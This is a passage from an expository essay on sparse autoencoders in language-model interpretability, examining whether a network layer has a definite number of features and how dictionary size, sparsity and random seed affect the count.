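| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The layer has 768 dimensions, so the smallest dictionary is the same size as the layer and the largest is 128 times that size. The active count barely changes after the first few rows. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, by 0.50 at the first doubling and 0.07 at the last, so no size in the table stands out as correct. If the error had levelled off at 12,288 latents, for example, that would have been some reason to think the layer stores about that many features. Our two researchers with 4,000 and 16,000 representations could each have got their number just by choosing that dictionary size.

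The larger SAEs might do better because they contain features that the smaller ones lack, or because they describe the same features in more detail. To find out, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. Suppose we add a latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had this information and now includes it twice. They call this kind of latent a reconstruction latent, and instead of adding it, they replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE with it.

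Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by direction. They classed a latent as novel if it overlapped by less than 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE overlap with it by about 0.3. When this latent fires, the error is higher than on other inputs by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one. By adding novel latents and swapping the others, they could turn each SAE into the next larger one, from 768 latents up to 12,288. On average, both kinds of change reduced the error.

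A larger dictionary therefore contains some new features and some finer versions of old ones. Many latents still stay much the same from one size to the next, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts. In the example, 657 latents are new and the other 879 roughly replace the original 768. These numbers depend on the threshold of 0.7. Shi and colleagues point out that the overlaps vary continuously, and Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for another model, Gemma 2 2B.

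A larger dictionary is not always more accurate either. He et al. found that in some parts of Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the activation vectors with an SAE's reconstructions preserved the model's performance less reliably with 65,000 latents than with 16,000.

The number of latents can differ from the number of features because the SAE may miss some features, split or merge others, or contain latents that match nothing in the network.

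### Features that an SAE misses

Even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet seems to miss many features. Claude can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. In searches like this, they gave Claude a phrase that named the thing and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A person then judged whether any of the latents' descriptions specifically identified that thing.

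The SAE might lack a latent for a borough because Claude has no separate feature for that borough, rather than because the SAE missed the feature. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a network could identify by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with a feature for places in New York state.

Whether an SAE has a latent for a concept depends heavily on how often the concept is mentioned. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 examples of each. An SAE had about a 50% chance of having a latent for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the SAE with 12 million live latents, that frequency is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance for a concept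 that appears once in a billion tokens.

If this rule continues to hold, larger dictionaries will keep finding rarer features, and the count will depend on when researchers stop enlarging them. But it is unclear whether the rare concepts are missing only from the SAE or also from Claude. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to Claude's training text, so they could not tell which training text mattered.

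We might try to estimate the missing features from how much of the activation vectors an SAE fails to reconstruct. For Claude, this was up to 35% of the variance, a measure of how much the vectors differ from their average. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for a layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is

0.186 + 2.708 × (dictionary size)^(−0.317)

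This gives an unexplained variance of 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, however large the dictionary, though this limit extrapolates well beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues tested. Some of the unexplained variance may come from rare features, and some from structure that is active on nearly every input, which an SAE tends to leave out because of the sparsity penalty. We therefore cannot convert it into a number of missing features.

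### Features that an SAE divides

Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few other characters. As Leask and colleagues describe, three latents replaced it in a larger SAE: one fired on letters in base64, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Replacing one latent with several more specific ones is called feature splitting. Similarly, the smallest of three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

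Splitting might mean that the network has the finer features and the small SAE lumped them together. But an SAE's loss can also reward splitting when the finer features don't exist. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues drew points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. For every λ up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Anyone who chose the dictionary with the lower loss would have counted 1,000 features.

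Large SAEs may also use one latent for a combination of features, such as "blue square", because training favors activating fewer latents. To test whether latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 SAE dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

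The GPT-2 dictionary had a latent for Albert Einstein, for example. The meta-SAE rebuilt its direction from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To check whether these decompositions made sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

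The 2,304 meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which is too little to conclude that they are the real units. If the 49,152 latents were only combinations of meta-latents, the figure should have been much closer to 100%. Leask and colleagues also studied only the directions and, as Shi and colleagues note, did not test activations or change anything in the network. We therefore do not know whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The meta-latents do resemble the latents in the 3,072-latent GPT-2 SAE, which suggests that the small and large dictionaries describe much of the same material at different levels of detail.

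### Absorption and merging

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a kind of division that is harder to notice, which they call absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" should activate both on this word. But if the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, it can reconstruct the input just as well without activating the "starts with S" latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

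Chanin and colleagues first showed this with artificial data made from four features at right angles. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent for each. They then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did. The common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs with both features, and the rarer feature's latent came to represent the two together. The SAE still had the correct total of four latents, but an average of 0.35 latents were active per input, when an average of 0.40 features were present.

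"A is for Absorption" describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this absorption. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to give the right first letter, but it made little difference if the "starts with S" part was removed from the latent first. The paper reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. All these tests were about first letters, so we do not know how common absorption is for other features.

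Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together, and that smaller dictionaries merge more. So to choose a dictionary size that neither splits nor merges features, we would already need to know roughly how many features there are. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the network itself may merge features that occur together, in which case an SAE that also merges them would describe the network correctly.

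### Setting the active count

Even with enough latents, an SAE can learn the wrong features if its active count is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated vectors from 50 features, with an average of 11 present per vector. An SAE with an active count of 11 learned the true features. With an active count of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features. With an active count of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

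An SAE limited to too few active latents has to leave something out of each reconstruction. If two features usually occur together and the SAE can use only one latent for them, a latent that points between them captures more of the vector than one that points along either. With an active count of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given active count, which in this case would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

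Nobody knows the true active count of a real network, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. When latents mix the same features, their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest when the SAE's active count was correct. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply as the active count fell below about 200. SAEs with active counts near 200 also worked best for detecting named properties of a text from just a few latents. Many public SAEs have an active count below 100, which this evidence suggests is too low.

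The estimate of 200 is rough. In one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly the same over a wide range of active counts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. The absorption study also suggests lower values for the same model. Its latents for first letters were cleanest at active counts of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the best settings.

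### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training with random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. If an SAE finds the features a network really has, it should find nearly the same features when trained with a different seed.

Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

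They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in each SAE had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per SAE, so the nine together contain more than 100,000 different latents, although each SAE has only 32,768. Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore probably lacks some interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced.

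Results for other SAEs are less discouraging. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of 3,072 latents trained with different seeds and found a match for 94% of the latents. Their SAEs had much smaller dictionaries and used the standard design instead of TopK, both of which Paulo and Belrose found to make SAEs agree more.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in at most 5%. Switching off many unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction, while switching off a quarter as many stable ones clearly damaged it. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable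 latents were more likely to mention phrases, such as "so as to".

This suggests counting only the stable latents. But Gerasimov and colleagues also tried other types of SAE on the same layer with the same dictionary size, and the number of stable latents varied. (In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent learns its own threshold for firing.)

| SAE type | Active count | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable | Number of stable latents |
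|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% | 13,300 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% | 10,200 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% | 10,100 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% | 8,600 |

The standard SAE has the most stable latents but explains the least variance, so we can't decide which row to trust from stability alone. Training the TopK SAE for longer reduced its share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8%.

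Counting only stable latents could also leave out real features. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread through the whole space, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane much more consistently than the directions in it. Similarly, the unstable latents in GPT-2 rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy much the same part of the space in every run. SAEs may be unable to determine how many features are in that part of the space, even if there is a definite number.

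### Latents that match nothing

Some latents may not correspond to any feature. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only when others did. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. A typical latent overlapped with its closest true feature by only 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required, and the active count was about ten times too high. The result shows that a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the latents match features. However, Plascencia covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, and Chanin and colleagues recovered all four of their features when the features were independent.

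A convincing description also does not guarantee that a latent corresponds to something the network learned to use. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the latents still got high scores for their descriptions. This can happen because even a random network responds differently to different words, so a latent can pick up a pattern in the text that the network never learned to use. Few of these latents reappeared when the seed changed, so checking for stability would have caught the problem.

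People made the same mistake in a study of BERT, an older language model, that Shi and colleagues describe. The participants looked at the sentences that gave the highest values along various directions. They found a common pattern for 80% of the model's own neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

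### Using an SAE without a full count

Researchers can use SAEs without believing that the latents are a complete list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose describe the latents as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that works best for their task.

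In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) followed a similar approach when they used SAEs to make language models forget. They taught four models facts about invented authors and trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer. To make a model forget one author, they weakened the latents that fired more for that author than for the others. They then divided the damage to the model's answers about that author by the damage to its answers about the rest, so a higher ratio is better.

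For Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio rose from 3.1 with the smallest dictionary to 6.1 with the largest. For GPT-2 Large, it rose from 1.1 to 5.5. But for GPT-2 Small, it fell from 2.3 to 2.0, so the smallest dictionary was best. This helps anyone who wants to make GPT-2 Small forget something, but it is not evidence that a layer of the model has only 4,000 features. A dictionary can be good for this task if a few of its latents separate one author from the others, even if it misses or splits most of the remaining features.

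He and colleagues used their SAEs to find latents that fired often and strongly while a Qwen3 model was refusing a harmful request. They found that strengthening some of these latents could make the model refuse. This is evidence that those latents affect refusal, and it would still be evidence if the dictionary had four times as many latents. An explanation of refusal based on them does not depend on the total number of features in the layer. But anyone who prefers that explanation because it posits fewer representations than a rival still has to show that the difference does not come from the choice of dictionary size, sparsity or seed.

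## Judging whether there is a true count to find

The number of latents that researchers find depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity and even the random seed. This could be because a network has a definite number of features and SAEs measure it badly, or because no such number exists. The first possibility is like counting the coins in a locked box. We do not know the number, but weighing the box would give us evidence. The second is more like counting the hills in a mountain range. Better maps would not settle the number, because two summits with a high ridge between them could be one hill or two.

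Parsimony can be a reason to believe an explanation only if the layer has a definite number of features. If it does, at most one of our two researchers, with 4,000 and 16,000 representations, has the right number. The smaller number could then be more probable, for instance because the larger one needs an unexplained coincidence, as with the neutrinos. If there is no definite number, neither researcher is right or wrong about it, though the smaller count might still make the explanation easier to use.

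Some cases fall in between. The Alps may have no exact number of mountains, but someone who says they have three is still wrong. Climbers can make the number definite by adopting a rule about how far a summit must rise above the ridges around it. A different rule would give a different number, so we would want to know whether anything about a network itself favours one rule for counting its representations. Mathematicians have found conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data.

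### When only one sparse dictionary fits

Suppose we know the dictionary and want to find which of its directions make up a given activation vector. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad published a condition that guarantees a single answer. If at most k directions are active at once, the weights are unique as long as no group of 2k or fewer directions has a weighted sum of zero with nonzero weights. If two different sets of weights gave the same vector, subtracting one set from the other would produce such a sum, which the condition forbids.

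No two of the three arrows in the plane can cancel out, so the weights are unique if only one arrow is active at a time. All three together can cancel out, so the condition fails if two may be active. For example, the point h was both 2w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₃, and we had to ban negative weights to rule out the second answer. The condition limits the active count to half the number of dimensions, but not the size of the dictionary, since even a plane can hold a million arrows with no two on the same line.

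With a neural network, we do not know the dictionary either. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out how much data would determine both the dictionary and the weights. In the simplest case, only one direction is active at a time, so the vectors lie along, say, 100 different lines. Any other dictionary of 100 directions that uses one per vector must also have a direction along each line. It can differ only in the order and lengths of its directions, which do not affect the count.

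If two directions are active at a time, the vectors built from directions 1 and 2 span a plane, and those built from directions 1 and 3 span another. The two planes meet in a line along direction 1. A rival dictionary has to produce the same planes, so it has to contain the same lines. This argument requires enough vectors to determine every plane. Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random vectors from every possible set of k active directions are enough. With 16,000 directions, that is about 384 million vectors if two are active at a time, and about 10⁶⁷ if 20 are. Fewer might also be enough.

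An earlier theorem by Michal Aharon and colleagues also needed assumptions about the rival dictionary, such as that its directions do not cancel out either. Hillar and Sommer need only assume that the rival has the same size and the same maximum active count. Assuming the same size is still a serious restriction when the aim is to count directions. If 16,000 directions produced the data, the theorem rules out a different set of 16,000, but not a set of 4,000 or 60,000. In *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) partly relaxed this restriction by showing that researchers can recover some or all of the original directions from noisy data even if they overestimate the size of the dictionary.

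### The atomic theory

In 2026, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, whose work on linear accessibility came up earlier, published a theorem that compares dictionaries of different sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* starts from a postulate about a network's activation vectors. For every input x, the vector is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here M is the number of atoms, a₁ to a_M are the atomic directions, and z₁(x) to z_M(x) are the strengths of the atomic features on input x. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero on any input. Peng and colleagues call K the description length, which more often means a number of bits. They also require that no group of 2K or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out, which is a stricter version of Donoho and Elad's condition.

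The theorem also requires the features to be rich, meaning that any K of them can occur together and that their strengths vary enough for the resulting vectors to spread through all K dimensions. For example, if K is 2, the vectors for French texts that mention dogs must not all lie on a few lines within the plane spanned by the French and dog features.

Now take any other dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly and whose directions also stay clear of cancelling out. Let m be its size and k its maximum active count. Peng and colleagues prove that:

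- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are the same.
- If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K.

The proof begins with the vectors that use one particular set of K atoms. These vectors fill K dimensions, and the rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of k directions to cover them. Finitely many lines cannot cover a plane, and the same is true in higher dimensions, so a single set of k directions must cover all K dimensions. It follows that k is at least K, that each atom's direction is a combination of the rival's directions, and that any K atoms together use at most k of these. Peng and colleagues show that if k is less than 2K, we can pair every atom with a different rival direction that it uses, so the rival dictionary has at least as many directions as there are atoms. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves and used AI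 to prove the general ones, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results.

If a layer has 16,000 atoms with at most 20 active, an exact dictionary with fewer directions must therefore use at least 40 on some inputs. A further theorem gives a stronger limit for almost every set of atomic directions. In d dimensions, as long as m is larger than d, the rival must have

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

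In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a dictionary of 12,000 directions would have to use at least 251 of them at once. A dictionary of 4,000 would have to use at least 751, but the condition on cancelling allows at most 500. So if the researcher with 16,000 representations has found the atoms, the one with 4,000 has at best an approximation.

On these assumptions there is a true count, M, which is the size of the smallest dictionary that reproduces the activation vectors exactly with the lowest possible maximum active count. But the theorem does not show that real networks satisfy the postulate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion might make people doubt the postulate.

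Richness is also a demanding assumption. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. It could have six directions and use two at a time, or nine directions, one for each combination, and use one at a time. If the strength of each colour and shape never varies, every red square produces the same activation vector, and both the smaller dictionary of six directions and the sparser dictionary of nine reconstruct it exactly.

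The theorem does not apply here because the features are not rich. Their strengths do not vary, and red never occurs with blue. If the strengths of red and square varied independently, the vectors for red squares would spread over a plane. A single direction could not reproduce them, so the dictionary of nine would fail. Whether a real network has a definite number of features may therefore depend on how their strengths vary.

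### How an SAE that is too small could find real atoms

Nobody can check the postulate by finding all the atoms, because M is unknown and probably very large. Peng and colleagues therefore ask what an SAE would learn if it had fewer latents than there are atoms. Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers every atom for which

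p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. They call this the recovery principle. As m increases, T(m) gets smaller, so larger SAEs recover more atoms, beginning with the most common. This holds only if the SAE has the right maximum active count and comes close to the lowest possible error, and if any two atoms often enough occur without each other.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea by imagining someone who has to describe their day with a small vocabulary. If they always see a tree beside a sidewalk, a single word for both would save space. But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word for the absence of a sidewalk. They would then have two words, the same number as if they had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and would need both to describe the lone tree instead of just one.

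The guarantee is weak. If the share of inputs for the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², and C is 1, then T(m) is proportional to roughly 1/m, and the SAE is guaranteed to recover only the √m most common atoms. That is 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

Another version of the principle covers hierarchies, in which one feature is always active when another is. Every text about a cat is about a pet, for example. The directions are then not unique, because for any number λ above zero,

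z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

If a₁ stands for pets and a₂ for cats, we can subtract λ times the pet direction from the cat direction and make up for it by increasing the strength of "pet" whenever "cat" is active. Researchers who choose different values of λ will disagree about the cat direction, but they will agree that there are two features and on when each is active, so this ambiguity does not affect the count.

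### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors for about 90 million texts. The active count rose from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

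If the theory is right, many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a latent persistent if it had a match in all the larger SAEs. They also retrained some of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed.

| SAE size | Number of larger SAEs | Persistent latents, Gemini | Persistent latents, Nemotron | Latents that match after a change of seed, Gemini |
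|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) | 92% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) | 87% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) | 54% |

Latents that fire on more texts were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts, although the pattern was less clear in the smallest SAEs. The theory also allows for the differences between seeds and sizes in the last section, because an SAE that is too small is certain to find only the most common atoms. But the number of persistent latents rises at every step in the table, so these tests give no estimate of M.

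SAEs trained on different data should also share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues split their data once at random and once by whether a dataset used Wikipedia, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each part. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one SAE had a match in another. When they instead used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, at most 15% of the directions matched, and usually about 1%.

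The last prediction is that a large enough SAE will have latents for both a broad feature and the narrower ones within it. Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, with the countries and continents of cities, and with the classification of species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level. Some broad features disappeared as the SAE got larger and then came back. For each size, the table shows how often the best latent for "starts with A" fired on four groups of words:

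| SAE size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with the features "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent learns a mixture that fires on both cats and dogs. With two latents, it learns one for "pet" and "cat" together and another for "pet" and "dog" together, so each text needs only one active latent, but no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn one latent per feature, but each text then needs two active latents. A tight limit on how many latents can be active at once can therefore prevent a separate "pet" latent, even in a large dictionary.

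They found that the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same active count as the largest, and concluded that setting the active count too low may be the main cause of feature splitting. They suspect the same problem in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where one latent for San Francisco became eleven. In their main experiment, however, the active count rose with the dictionary size, so "starts with A" may have returned more because of the higher active count than because of the larger dictionary.

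### How far the tests support a true count

A similarity of 0.7 is far more than we would expect by chance in thousands of dimensions, but it is still a loose match, because two directions with this similarity are about 46 degrees apart. A latent could therefore match one latent in a larger SAE and another in an even larger one, even if those two are at right angles to each other. A latent that mixes two directions can also match one of them closely enough to be mistaken for an atom. In the Gemini SAE with 2,048 latents, the direction of the latent for "ab" words contained 0.85 of the "ab" direction from the largest SAE and 0.36 of its "starts with A" direction. Its similarity to the "ab" direction is about 0.85, so it would count as a match.

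Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when they fire. When they required a correlation of at least 0.7 between two latents' activations, 60% of Gemini's latents and 66% of Nemotron's persisted at size 4,096. In one set of simulations, where the researchers built the data from atoms and set the right active count, 94 to 96% persisted, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The difference could mean that the SAEs for real models had the wrong active count or needed more training, or that the atomic theory is only partly true of these models.

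The comparison with principal components shows that similar data do not make every method agree. But stable directions do not have to be atoms. If two collections of text both discuss football, any method that groups similar texts might find a football direction in each. Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs for the two embedding models. With 131,072 latents, about 11,000 had a match in the other model at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. The number of shared features therefore also depends on the threshold.

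The theorem about smaller dictionaries assumes that the atoms reproduce every activation vector exactly, which no SAE does. If we accept some error, dictionaries of several sizes may be good enough, so any rule for counting must include how much error to accept. Embedding models may also differ from the models that generate text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models next.

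### Splitting that comes from the method

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a different reason why features split. Dorrell proved that the best dictionary for the standard loss, which penalizes the sum of the weights, never has a latent that is active only when another one is. So it cannot have one latent for dogs and another for labradors, even if the network represents both.

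To see why, suppose the two directions are at right angles and each has a weight of 1, for a total of 2. Now tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction by adding a tenth of the dog direction to it. The labrador latent needs a weight of about 1.005 to contribute as much as before, but it now also supplies a tenth of the dog direction, so the weight for "dog" can fall to 0.9. The reconstruction stays the same while the total falls to 1.905. If labradors could occur without dogs, some inputs would need a negative weight for "dog" to cancel the added part, which the loss does not allow. But every labrador is a dog, so tilting the direction always reduces the penalty.

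Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making latents that do not fire together. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no pair that broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data, though some pairs broke it on French text and on computer code. We therefore cannot conclude from feature splitting that a network has only the narrow features.

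Dorrell also asks whether splitting stops as the dictionary grows. If an input activates two latents, a single latent in exactly the direction of that input could replace them and lower the loss. With no limit on size, the best dictionary can therefore have one latent for each direction in which the data lie, and in the extreme one for each input. When Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents for points in the shape of a cross, it used only four, one for each arm. But for varied text, the number of latents could keep rising as researchers collect more of it, in which case the count would measure the sample of text instead of the network.

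This does not directly contradict the results on embedding models. The SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained had a fixed active count and no penalty on the weights, so a second active latent added no penalty if it was within the limit. In the largest Gemini SAE they found about 115,000 pairs of a broader and a narrower latent, such as "jazz" and "John Coltrane". Dorrell's rule excludes only pairs in which the broader latent fires every time the narrower one does, and Peng and colleagues did not require this of their pairs. Dorrell's results are for the standard loss and, as Dorrell notes, do not cover every SAE design.

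Their theory avoids the extreme of one latent per input by requiring that small groups of directions never come close to cancelling out. Latents for two nearly identical texts would break this rule, because subtracting one latent's direction from the other's leaves almost nothing. But training does not enforce the rule. Their largest SAE had one latent for about every 700 texts, so the tests cannot show whether the broad features would survive in a dictionary large enough to memorise single texts.

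### Doubts about a complete list

Many of the tests support what Smith calls the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions. A true count requires something closer to the strong version, that we can describe everything the network does in terms of such directions. Smith points out that many examples of the weak version are not strong evidence for the strong one. A layer could have thousands of clear directions and also contain structure that does not divide into directions.

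Smith also doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of all the breeds, and "greyhound" is not obviously simpler. This is a problem for anyone who wants each feature to match a concept, but less so for the atomic theory. The theory defines atoms by sparsity and exact reconstruction, so an atom need not mean anything to people. In a later review of the essay, Smith calls this kind of theory more defensible but remains sceptical of it.

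Another of Smith's objections comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without any internal state that stands for it. A chess program could move its knights correctly through the interaction of many small processes, although no part of it represents the rule for knights. Claude could name London boroughs for which researchers found no SAE latents. A larger SAE might find them, but if the knowledge is only in the way the network computes, no dictionary of activation vectors will contain it, however large. Even a definite count of atoms would then not measure how many things the network knows.

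In the comments on the essay, Smith wrote that the strong version seems to predict a set of true features that a wide enough SAE should converge on, and that there was no known evidence of this even in toy models. The later simulations and the persistent latents are evidence of this kind. Smith also considered the circle of weekdays a counterexample to the idea that all features are one-dimensional. Peng and colleagues reply that a few atoms whose strengths vary together can produce such a shape, in which case we would count the atoms.

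The persistent latents are also evidence against a low count, even if the total is unknown. In the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents, 15,881 had a match in both larger SAEs. If the model has only 4,000 features, there must be another reason why so many other directions keep reappearing. They could be common combinations of features, like the nine coloured shapes. Researchers could test this by checking whether the strengths of the supposed parts vary independently. If they do, a single direction could not reproduce the combination.

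## Deciding which number to rank explanations by

Two researchers who agree on every question about method could still disagree about which of two dictionaries for the same layer is more parsimonious. This could happen even if both dictionaries reproduce every activation vector exactly and the researchers agree about when and how strongly each latent is active. They could compare the dictionaries by at least four numbers: the dictionary size, the active count, an effective number that gives little weight to rarely used latents, and the description length in bits.

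### Six latents or nine

The coloured shapes from the last section, which Leask and colleagues also use as an example, show that the first two numbers can rank explanations differently. The dictionary with six latents, which we can call the separate dictionary, has two active for each object. The combined dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and only one is active for each object. The separate dictionary is therefore smaller but has a higher active count.

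The gap widens quickly as we add attributes. If objects have four attributes with ten possible values each, there are 10,000 combinations. We could also combine only some of the attributes:

| Attributes that share latents | Dictionary size | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 |
| One pair | 120 | 3 |
| Two pairs | 200 | 2 |
| Three together, one alone | 1,010 | 2 |
| All four | 10,000 | 1 |

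We can reject the dictionary of 1,010 latents because the dictionary of 200 is smaller and has the same active count. To choose among the other four, we have to decide how many extra latents in the dictionary are worth one fewer active latent.

Ranking explanations by size alone or active count alone leads to an extreme. If only size matters, we should never use more directions than the layer has dimensions, since that many can already describe every vector. Minimising only the active count gives one latent for each input, as in the last section. The theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* rules out that result but still puts the active count first. If colours and shapes always have the same strength, it therefore selects the nine combinations as the atoms. The dictionary that represents colours and shapes separately has exactly twice their active count, the least the theorem allows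 for a smaller dictionary.

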